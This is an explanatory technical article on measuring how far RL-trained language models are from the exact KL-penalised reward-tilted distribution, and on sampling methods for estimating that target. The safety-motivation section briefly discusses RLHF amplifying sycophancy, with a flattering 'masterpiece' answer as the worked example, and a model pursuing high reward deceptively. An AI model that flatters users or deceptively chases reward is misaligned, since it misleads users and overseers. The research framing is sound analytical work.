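# Measuring how far RL-trained language models are from the exact reward-tilted distribution

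## What is the reward-tilted distribution, and why measure the distance to it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a finished output gives the probability of the whole output, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could write. Developers first train the network to predict text, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes outputs, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, in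 which case the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, the score more often comes from a program that checks the answer.

If a language model is trained only to maximise reward and one output earns the highest reward, the best policy is to write that output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this holds even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. To avoid this, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The exact solution to the penalised problem is the reward-tilted distribution, which is obtained by multiplying the starting model's probability of each output by the exponential of that output's scaled reward, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Training only approximates this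 distribution, so how close a trained model gets has to be measured.

### The objective and its optimum

Call the model before reward training the base model, $\pi_0$. (It may already have gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers; what counts is that the penalty refers to it.) Call the trained model, seen as a distribution over whole outputs, the policy $q$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $p'$ over the same outputs is

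$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}.$$

This is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over outputs drawn from $p$. It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The order of the arguments matters because the average is over outputs drawn from the first one.

The training objective is the mean reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the base model:

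$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward has to be gained to justify one more nat of drift. To find the best $q$, define the tilted distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add to one. Now write out the divergence of an arbitrary policy from it:

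$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)=\log Z+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_q[r]=\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}J(q).$$

The objective can be rearranged as $J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $q=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the proof in this form, which requires only that the reward be bounded above. If the search is limited to a family of policies, such as those one network can express, the best member is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$. For any policy, the gap between its objective and the maximum is $\beta$ times this distance from the target.

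To illustrate the formula, suppose a user asks whether a poem is good, and the model can give only the three answers in the table.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Weight, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.25 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It needs work." | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| "It has promise." | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 16.4 | 0.052 |
| "It is a masterpiece." | 0.10 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 298.1 | 0.946 |
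| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.154 | 1 | Z = 315.1 | 1 |

Each weight is the base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the tilted probability. The strength of the tilt is $\lambda=1/\beta$. At β = 1 (λ = 1), the mean reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, the drift is 0.30 nats, and all three answers stay common. At β = 0.25 (λ = 4), the mean reward is 1.94, the drift is 2.02 nats, and the flattering answer has nearly all the probability.

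Suppose training produced a policy that always says "It is a masterpiece." At β = 1, its reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$, is 1.07 nats, and its objective is −0.30, worse than the base model's 0.5. At β = 0.25, its reverse KL is only 0.055 nats, and its objective is 1.424, which is 0.014 below the optimum. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,q)$, is infinite in both cases because the target assigns some probability to answers that the policy never gives. Reverse KL is large when the policy produces outputs that are unlikely under the target, while forward KL is large when the policy rarely produces outputs that are likely under the target. The training objective contains only reverse KL, so at small β it penalizes a policy only slightly for dropping answers.

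### Pass/fail rewards and the filtered model

When a program marks each output right or wrong, the reward is 1 or 0, and the tilt multiplies every passing output by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. The proportions among passing outputs therefore stay as they were in the base model, and only the total share of passing outputs, the validity, goes up. If the base model passes with probability $A$, the validity of the tilted distribution is

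$$\frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-A+A\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

As β goes to zero, this tends to one, and the tilted distribution tends to the filtered model, which is the base model conditioned on passing, with failing outputs removed and the rest rescaled. In the poem example, if the two encouraging answers pass and "It needs work." fails, the filtered model gives "It has promise." three times in four and "It is a masterpiece." one time in four, keeping the base model's 3:1 ratio. Among all distributions that always pass, the filtered model has the least drift, $-\log A$, which is 0.92 nats here. For this reason, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) proposes it as the ideal target for training with a checker.

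The validity that a given β produces depends on how often the base model passes. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% validity requires a β of about 0.23 when the base model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 when it passes half the time. Comparing models trained from different base models at equal β therefore does not compare them at equal validity.

Reverse KL is also not a useful measure of a policy's distance to the filtered model, because it is infinite for any ordinary policy, however good. The filtered model gives failing outputs probability zero, while an ordinary language model gives every sequence some probability. The reverse KL is infinite even for the exact tilted distribution at every β above zero, although the filtered model is its limit as β goes to zero and Dymetman shows that the forward KL between them goes to zero.

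### PPO, GRPO and DPO

None of this can be applied directly to a real model, because $Z$ is a sum over all outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ outputs of exactly 100 tokens. Most of the training runs that researchers have compared with the exact target used one of three algorithms, each of which avoids computing the full sum.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from the policy's own samples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe, in which developers fold the penalty into the reward, scoring each output by $r-\beta\log(q/\pi_0)$, and use PPO to maximise that score. PPO estimates how much better each sampled choice did than expected (its advantage), usually with the help of a second network called a critic, and raises or lowers the probability of the choice accordingly. PPO's distinctive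 feature, described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is that it clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, so that pushing the ratio outside a narrow band around 1 in one update does not improve the objective. PPO thus approaches the optimum in many small, noisy steps. It never evaluates $Z$ or $\pi^*$, and outputs that the policy never samples contribute nothing to the updates.

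*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the policy writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the wrong ones get −0.38; if four are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term, which is not divided by the standard deviation. Because the standard deviation differs from question to question, the balance between reward and penalty does too, and a nominal β no longer fixes one strength of tilt. Besides leaving $Z$ uncomputed, GRPO in this form therefore pulls towards a somewhat different optimum. The textbook *Reinforcement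 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division favours questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong. It also notes that without the division, questions with just a few correct answers, which may teach the most, count for less.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither sampling during training nor a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for $\pi^*$ to get $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards, so $\log Z$ cancels. This gives a classification loss on a fixed set of answer pairs, which raises the log-ratio $\log(q/\pi_0)$ of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. In the ideal case, the minimiser is exactly the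 tilted distribution for the reward behind the preferences. But the loss constrains the policy only on the answers in the data, and the probabilities of all other outputs depend on how the network generalises.

### Why the distance matters

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as the result of Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief on evidence. If the rewards are shifted so that none is above zero, $\pi^*$ doesn't change, and $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the probability that an output counts as "good". In the poem example at β = 1, this probability is 0.14 for the first answer, 0.37 for the second and 1 for the third. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given that it is good is $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which is the tilted distribution. The base model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, the tilted distribution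 is the posterior, and $Z$ is the probability that an output from the base model is good. The KL-penalised objective divided by β is a lower bound on $\log Z$, and raising such a bound is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior.

This lets us distinguish two kinds of failure. The reward may describe the wrong target, or the policy may miss a target that the reward describes well. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution is the base model multiplied by 1 for outputs without a curse and by 0 for the rest, then renormalised. (Their text swaps the 1 and the 0, but the intention is clear.) The distance to $\pi^*$ measures how closely the trained policy matches the target, not whether the target is the right one, so a policy can match the tilted distribution of a bad reward perfectly and still be a bad model.

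Whether a model should aim for $\pi^*$ is disputed, but the dispute doesn't affect the measurement of a model's distance from it. One objection is that a system that has to act should arguably just choose the best output, and that anyone who values variety could write it into the reward. Korbak and colleagues reply that even in translation, where a user wants one answer, a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

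The measurement matters most for arguments that treat the trained model as the base model plus a condition. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) builds a safety strategy on this idea. It treats a pre-trained language model as a predictor of the world and suggests conditioning it on carefully chosen observations. Reward training could impose conditions that are hard to write into a prompt. For instance, a reward of 1 if a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise corresponds to conditioning on a cat being in the frame. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that RLHF does produce a predictive model implementing some condition of the pre-trained distribution, which the paper judges "plausible, but uncertain". The alternative that concerns Hubinger and colleagues is an agent that pursues high reward, perhaps deceptively. If the hypothesis is true, developers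 can make the model safer by choosing the condition well, but they have no such assurance if it is false.

Hubinger and colleagues write that if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. But that result describes the optimum of the objective, while the hypothesis is about the model that training produces. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later thesis that reprints the 2022 derivation, also separates the two. It says that RLHF conditions the base model in the limit, and that it is a stronger claim that policies trained in practice are best seen as conditional models. Hubinger and colleagues already had one piece of evidence against the stronger claim. Models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one rewarded way of answering and stop producing others that would score as well,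 which the exact optimum would not do.

Other safety results have the same form. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a theorem about the exact optimum: for any feature $g$ of an output, such as whether it flatters the user,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}.$$

Tilting increases flattery exactly when flattery and the exponentiated reward have positive covariance across the base model's outputs. In the poem example at β = 1, the covariance for "It is a masterpiece." is 0.523. Dividing by the mean exponentiated reward, 2.154, gives 0.243, which is the increase in that output's probability from 0.10 to 0.343. Such theorems are attractive because one can compute this change from the base model and the reward before any training.

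How far theorems about the optimum carry over to a trained policy depends on the gap. By Pinsker's inequality, the frequency of any yes/no feature under $q$ differs from its frequency under $\pi^*$ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)/2}$. A gap of 0.02 nats keeps every such difference within 10 percentage points. A gap of 1 nat allows differences of up to 71 points, so a theorem about the optimum then constrains the policy very little. Even a small gap allows large relative changes in the frequency of rare outputs. If the target produces a behaviour once in a million outputs and the policy produces it once in ten thousand, the behaviour is a hundred times more frequent under the policy but adds only about 0.0004 nats to the gap.

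Measuring the distance is more useful for refuting the conditioning hypothesis than for confirming it. If the policy is far from every tilted version of the base model on ordinary prompts, the hypothesis is probably wrong as an exact description. A small distance would support the hypothesis on those prompts, but the hypothesis also covers how the model generalises to untested situations.

### Where a gap can come from

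One reason a policy may miss the target is that the algorithm optimises a different objective. GRPO does this by dividing by the standard deviation, and DPO does it when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. A cruder case is leaving out the KL penalty. Dymetman reports that some recent work on long chains of reasoning recommends this. With a pass/fail reward and no penalty, every distribution over passing outputs is equally optimal, from the filtered model to a policy that repeats one correct answer, so the algorithm and the starting point determine which one training reaches.

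The network may be unable to represent the target, as Korbak and colleagues already noted. This can happen because the reward depends on the finished text, while the model generates one token at a time. To sample from the filtered model, it must compute at every token how likely each continuation is to end in a pass, but it can repeat one memorised answer without this calculation. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some base models and quite simple checkers, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered model. He argues that when β is small, the closest policy in reverse KL that such a network can express will often be concentrated, so even perfect optimisation would reduce variety. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

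Training may not have converged. The gradient steps can stall in a local optimum or at a saddle point, or developers may end the run early, sometimes on purpose. More or better optimisation would help here, unlike when the problem is a limit on what the network can represent.

Finally, the run may have too little data. PPO and GRPO learn about the reward only from the outputs they sample, and DPO only from the pairs in its dataset, so a run can converge fully on its data and still assign the wrong probabilities to other outputs. The problem can be severe when good outputs are rare under the base model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, any post-training method that uses outcome rewards may need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model, though this case may not be typical. Several of these causes can act in one run, and telling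 them apart requires comparing the trained model with the exact target.

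## How can the exact distribution be computed or sampled?

Computing the weight $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ of any one output takes one pass through the base model and one call to the reward function. Computing the normalizing constant $Z$ and sampling outputs in the right proportions are harder. Methods for doing this range from exact sums to approximations with no usable error estimate, and nearly all of them require a lot of compute as outputs get longer or β gets smaller.

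### Listing every output

The most direct method is enumeration, which means listing every output, computing each output's weight, adding the weights to get $Z$, and dividing each weight by $Z$. The resulting distribution is exact up to rounding, and so are the KL divergences between it and any policy whose probabilities the experimenter can compute.

With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^T$ outputs of length $T$. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token outputs. Computing their probabilities under the base model takes only 50,258 passes, because each pass gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. But the reward function has to score each output separately. At 1,000 outputs a second, that takes 29 days for two-token outputs and about 4,000 years for three-token outputs. For twenty tokens,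 there are about $10^{94}$ outputs. Experimenters who want an exact sum therefore use a small vocabulary and short outputs. With ten symbols and six positions, for example, there are only a million outputs.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling produces exact samples from $\pi^*$ without computing $Z$, provided the experimenter knows $r_{\max}$, the highest reward any output can earn. Draw an output from the base model and accept it with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$. Otherwise discard it and draw again. An output with the highest reward always gets through, while one that scores β less gets through 37% of the time. The chance that a given round produces and accepts $y$ is $\pi_0(y)\,e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, which is proportional to $\pi^*(y)$, so the accepted outputs are independent draws from the target. Summing over all outputs gives the acceptance rate:

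$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}=\frac{Z}{e^{r_{\max}/\beta}}.$$

The observed acceptance rate therefore also provides an estimate of $Z$, with a relative error of at most about $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ acceptances.

If the base model's rewards are uniform on $[0,1]$, then $Z=\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ and the acceptance rate is $\beta(1-e^{-1/\beta})$, which is about 10% at β = 0.1 and 1% at β = 0.01. In the earlier example with three answers about a poem, the rate is 29% at β = 1 and 10.6% at β = 0.25. It can't fall below 10% in that example, because the best answer has a base probability of 0.10. In general, as β shrinks, the acceptance rate falls towards the base model's probability of giving an answer with the highest possible reward. That probability may be close to zero if the reward model's scores are finely graded.

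With a pass/fail reward and β close to zero, rejection sampling amounts to drawing from the base model until an output passes. If the base model passes with probability $A$, this takes $1/A$ draws on average. Larger β requires fewer draws, because the procedure also accepts each failing output with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$.

The number of draws needed for exact sampling depends on the condition. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021), Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues required every output from the small version of GPT-2 to contain the word "Wikileaks", which appears in about one in 10,000 of the model's outputs. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues used TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and required a classifier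 to rate the opening of the story as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Getting exact samples under this condition could take hundreds of thousands of draws. For a milder target, they accepted each 20-token opening with a probability equal to the classifier's toxicity score. This score is never above 1, so they knew the bound in advance, but collecting 2,000 exact samples still took several hours.

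### When the highest reward is unknown

A reward model usually outputs an unbounded number, and finding its maximum over all texts is as infeasible as listing them. If the experimenter's guess for $r_{\max}$ is too high, the samples remain exact but the acceptance rate falls. At β = 0.1, a guess that is 0.5 too high reduces it by a factor of 148. A guess that is too low is worse because the samples may no longer be exact. Outputs with rewards above the guess would need an acceptance probability greater than 1, but the sampler can only accept them with probability 1, so it produces too few of them.

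Quasi-rejection sampling, which Eikema and colleagues introduced, accepts this error and measures it. The method also allows the draws to come from some other distribution than the base model. Call this the proposal $m$, and define the importance weight

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{m(y)}.$$

The experimenter picks a finite cap $c$, draws $y$ from $m$, and accepts it with probability $\min(1,\,w(y)/c)$. The accepted outputs follow a distribution proportional to $m(y)\min(w(y),c)$. If the cap is at least as large as every weight, this is ordinary rejection sampling and the samples are exact. If not, the total variation distance from the target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event, is at most the target's probability of outputs with $w(y)>c$. Raising $c$ reduces the error and the acceptance rate together. (In the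 original, this cap has the symbol β. It is unrelated to the KL weight.)

When the proposal is the base model, the weight is $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so capping the weight is the same as capping the reward. The sampler then draws exactly from the distribution tilted by the capped reward. In the poem example at β = 0.25, suppose the experimenter assumes the maximum reward is 1 when it is really 2. The sampler accepts 41% of draws instead of 10.6%, but it produces "It is a masterpiece." 24% of the time instead of 95%. The total variation distance from the true tilted distribution is 0.70, and the bound gives 0.95.

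A proposal closer to the target gives a better trade-off between acceptance rate and accuracy. Eikema and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write biographies, with an exponentially tilted target in which every subject is a scientist and half are women. Only 0.14% of the base model's biographies were of female scientists. Their proposal was a model trained towards this target in earlier work, which wrote about scientists 69% of the time and about women 27% of the time. Accepting one draw in ten raised these figures to 99.7% and 44.8%, with a total variation distance of 0.27 from the target. Accepting one in a thousand raised them to 99.8% and 49.5%. The method did worse on a paraphrasing task. With one acceptance in 100,000 draws, the distance was nearly zero for one of the three test sentences but still 0.20 and 0.42 for the other two.

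The error estimates may be unreliable because they come from weighted draws from the same proposal. If a million draws all miss an important region, the estimates of $Z$ and the distance will both be too small. The bound on the distance holds for any proposal, but raising the cap reduces the error to zero only if the proposal gives some probability to every output the target can produce. Common settings, such as sampling only from the 30 most likely next tokens, violate this condition, so some error remains however high the cap is.

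### Reweighting a fixed pool of samples

Instead of throwing outputs away, an experimenter can keep all of them and weight them. Draw $n$ outputs from the base model, score them, and give each the probability

$$\hat\pi(y_i)=\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}.$$

This method, self-normalised importance sampling, doesn't need $r_{\max}$, and the same pool of responses works for every β because changing β changes only the weights. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used it to approximate the optimal policy while studying how reward depends on the amount of preference data. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a four-billion-parameter model, tilted the pool, and computed the mean reward and the drift exactly on the pool.

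Exact on the pool is not exact for the language model, however. The average of the raw weights is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, but the normalised weights are biased because the denominator is random too. A pool of one output makes this obvious. Its only member gets probability 1 whatever its reward, so on average the "tilted" mean reward is the base model's. In the poem example at β = 0.25, that is 0.5 where the correct value is 1.94. For larger pools, the bias in the estimated average of a feature $f$ is approximately

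$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{2}\big(f(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]\big)\right].$$

The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and shifts the estimate away from the outputs with the largest weights, usually towards the base model.

A common check on the pool is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad w_i=e^{r(y_i)/\beta}.$$

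The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single output dominates. In the poem example, 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of about 560 at β = 1 and about 110 at β = 0.25. But if the pool happens to contain only poor outputs, the weights are fairly even and the effective sample size is misleadingly high. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a similar warning about using the variance of the weights in the sample to decide when an estimate has converged.

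They also prove how large the pool has to be. For a target $\pi^*$ and samples from $\pi_0$, the number needed is roughly

$$n\approx e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)},$$

provided that $\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ does not vary too much across the target's outputs. The reason is that a typical output of the target has about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)}$ times the probability under the target that it has under the base model. With many fewer draws than this, the pool probably contains no typical output at all. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the normalised estimate can then be almost completely wrong, assigning probability 1 to a set of outputs that the target rarely produces. The poem example at β = 0.25 has a drift of 2.02 nats, so the threshold is only about 7.5 samples. Even with ten, about a third of pools contain no "It is a masterpiece." and give zero probability to an answer that has 95% of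 the target. A drift of 10 nats calls for about 22,000 samples, and 20 nats for about 485 million.

The tilted distribution on a pool of 8,192 samples can drift at most $\log 8192\approx 9.0$ nats from the untilted pool, however small β is. It reaches this limit when all the probability is on the single best response. For prompts where the true target is further away, estimates from the pool are too low for both the drift and the reward.

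The same quantity connects reweighting to rejection sampling. Since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]/\beta-\log Z$, the expected number of draws per accepted sample is

$$\frac{e^{r_{\max}/\beta}}{Z}=e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)}\cdot e^{(r_{\max}-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r])/\beta}.$$

Rejection sampling needs more draws than reweighting a pool of outputs whenever the target's outputs score below the maximum. For uniform rewards at β = 0.1, rejection sampling needs 10 draws and reweighting needs 3.7, a factor of $e$ fewer. For the filtered model, both methods need about $1/A$ draws, because failing outputs get zero weight and the reweighted pool consists of the outputs that rejection sampling would have kept.

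Estimates start to be usable at the threshold, but precise ones can take many more samples. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) derives an error bound that shrinks only with the inverse fourth root of the sample size beyond this point, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples. Requirements based on the variance of the weights use the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ instead, and $1+\chi^2$ is never smaller than the exponential of the KL. If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution and β is a third of their standard deviation, the KL threshold is 90 samples and the chi-squared one is about 8,100. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that the applicable requirement depends on the class of quantities to be averaged and on whether the variance of the weights is finite.

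### Markov chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a different route and edits one text repeatedly. In its most common form, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the sampler proposes a change from $y$ to $y'$, for instance by replacing a word, and accepts it with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}\,g(y\mid y')}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,g(y'\mid y)}\right),$$

where $g$ is the probability of proposing each edit. Both sides of the ratio would carry the same $1/Z$, so it cancels. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) gives this cancellation as a main reason for using the method on text.

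If the Markov chain runs long enough, its outputs follow the target distribution, but the experimenter cannot tell from the run how long is enough. A chain can stay among variants of one text for the entire run while most of the target's probability lies elsewhere. Successive samples also resemble each other, and the algorithm does not give the probability with which it produced any of them, so its KL divergence from the target cannot be estimated directly. When Eikema and colleagues compared samplers at similar levels of efficiency, chains built on local edits satisfied the constraints less well and produced less fluent and less varied text than methods that propose whole outputs. Because the sampler's own error is unknown, it is poorly suited to measuring a gap of a nat or so.

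### Sequential Monte Carlo with twist functions

Rejection and reweighting both wait until a text is complete before using its reward. Sequential Monte Carlo acts earlier. It writes $K$ texts in parallel, one token at a time, and after each token it copies the promising partial texts and drops the others. To do this it needs a score for unfinished text. Zhao and colleagues use a "twist" function $\psi_t$, whose ideal value is the average exponentiated reward of the base model's continuations:

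$$\psi_t^*(y_{1:t})=\sum_{y_{t+1:T}}\pi_0(y_{t+1:T}\mid y_{1:t})\,e^{r(y_{1:T})/\beta}.$$

In the poem example at β = 1, with each word as one token, all three answers begin with "It", so the ideal twist after "It" is $Z=2.154$. After "It is", the ideal twist is $e^2=7.39$, because only the flattering answer remains possible. Multiplying the base model's probability of "is" by the ratio of the two twists gives $0.10\times 7.39/2.154=0.343$, the tilted probability of the flattering answer. Sampling token by token with ideal twists is therefore exact. But computing ideal twists requires summing over all continuations, which is enumeration again, so Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate them.

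Each step of the algorithm extends every partial text by one token from a proposal $m$ and then computes the weight

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})}{m(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})}\cdot\frac{\psi_t(y_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})}.$$

The sampler then draws $K$ partial texts with replacement in proportion to these weights and moves to the next token. At the last token, the true $e^{r/\beta}$ replaces the twist. The product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of $Z$ for any choice of twists, though bad twists make it noisier. Without resampling at the intermediate steps, the method reduces to importance weighting of complete texts.

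The proposal can be the base model, or it can use the twists directly by choosing each token in proportion to $\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})$. To learn the twists, Zhao and colleagues minimise the forward KL from the target's distribution over partial texts to the twisted model's at every length. They chose this direction so that a poorly learned early twist would not discard beginnings that lead to good endings. When exact samples are unavailable, training uses samples weighted by the true reward. With a pass/fail target, training can stall at the start, because if no output in the batch passes, every weight is zero and the network learns nothing.

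On the 99%-toxic stories, reweighting samples from the base model generally found no qualifying stories. With learned twists and resampling, the base model eventually gave near-exact samples, but proposals that used the twists directly needed orders of magnitude fewer texts. Resampling made little difference with these proposals because they already used the information in the twists.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how close this proposal comes to the target when it generates a single text with no reweighting. Its reverse and forward KL were 1.11 and 1.07 nats on the milder toxic-story target, 0.55 and 0.47 for one-star product reviews, and 23.9 and 8.9 when the task was to write 15 tokens that fit a given 10-token continuation. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, a forward KL of 1.07 requires about three samples per estimate, while 8.9 requires around 7,000. Learned twists thus reduce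 the number of samples needed, sometimes to only a few, but the samples still need to be weighted.

Training a twist network takes additional compute, and the network works for only one reward and one β unless the experimenter trains it to take β as an input. The largest base model in these experiments was GPT-2 Medium, and the texts had at most 20 generated tokens, so the results are weak evidence about essays or long chains of reasoning.

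Some decoding methods resemble this one but do not sample from the exact target. Zhao and colleagues discuss one by Mudgal and colleagues that exponentiates the average reward of the continuations, whereas the exact target requires averaging the exponentiated rewards. Suppose a partial text leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. At β = 0.25, exponentiating the average gives a weight of 55, while averaging the exponentials gives 1,491, so the decoder strongly undervalues beginnings whose endings are uncertain but may earn a high reward. Always choosing the highest-scoring token also fails to sample from the target, even with ideal twists.

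### Bounding log Z from both sides

An estimate of $Z$ is most useful with a limit on its error, and Zhao and colleagues obtain one by bounding $\log Z$ from below and from above. The simplest case uses one complete text from a proposal $m$ and the logarithm of its weight $w(y)$. Averaging this over the proposal gives a value that is too low, and averaging it over the target gives one that is too high:

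$$\mathbb{E}_{m}[\log w]=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log w]=\log Z+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,m).$$

To estimate each bound on $\log Z$, the experimenter takes the logarithm of the average weight of $K$ texts. For the lower bound, all $K$ come from the proposal. For the upper bound, one is an exact sample from the target and the other $K-1$ come from the proposal. In the poem example at β = 1, with the base model as proposal, $\log Z$ is 0.767. The bounds are 0.50 and 1.06 with one text, and 0.60 and 0.94 with two. Both converge to $\log Z$ as $K$ grows.

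The upper bound needs an exact sample because samples from the proposal alone cannot reveal which texts it misses. If most of $Z$ comes from texts that the proposal almost never generates, the weights of the texts it does generate look normal and the estimate of $Z$ settles at too low a value. An exact sample is probably one of the missed texts, and its large weight raises the upper bound. An approximate sample from the same flawed sampler would not raise it, so the upper bound and the estimate could agree while both were wrong.

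The sequential version works the same way. The exact sample occupies one of the $K$ places and keeps at least one copy at every resampling step, while the other places evolve as usual. The difference between the two bounds also limits the sampler's error. If the sampler picks one of its $K$ final texts with probability proportional to weight, the sum of the forward and reverse KL between that text's distribution and the target is at most this difference. These bounds hold on average over many runs, so the estimates from a single run can violate them.

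Rejection sampling can supply an exact sample if the target isn't too rare. Bidirectional Monte Carlo supplies one with no extra computation, but only for certain conditions. If the task is to fit text to a given continuation, for example, the base model can write 25 tokens, and the last 10 can be treated as the given continuation. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the base model conditioned on those 10. The experimenter can't choose the condition in advance, so this doesn't help with a particular prompt and reward. When Zhao and colleagues raised the toxicity score to the tenth power, which makes the tilt ten times stronger, they had no exact samples.

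### From log Z to both KL divergences

With $\log Z$ in hand, samples from the policy give the reverse KL, which equals $\log Z-J(q)/\beta$, where $J(q)$ is the training objective. Samples from the target give the forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{q(y)}+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]-\log Z.$$

Both estimates require only the probabilities that the policy and the base model give to each sampled text, and the text's reward. Any error in the estimate of $\log Z$ is added to the reverse KL estimate and subtracted from the forward KL estimate, so their sum is unaffected. The error is the same for every policy with the same target, so it cannot change which policy is estimated to be closer to that target.

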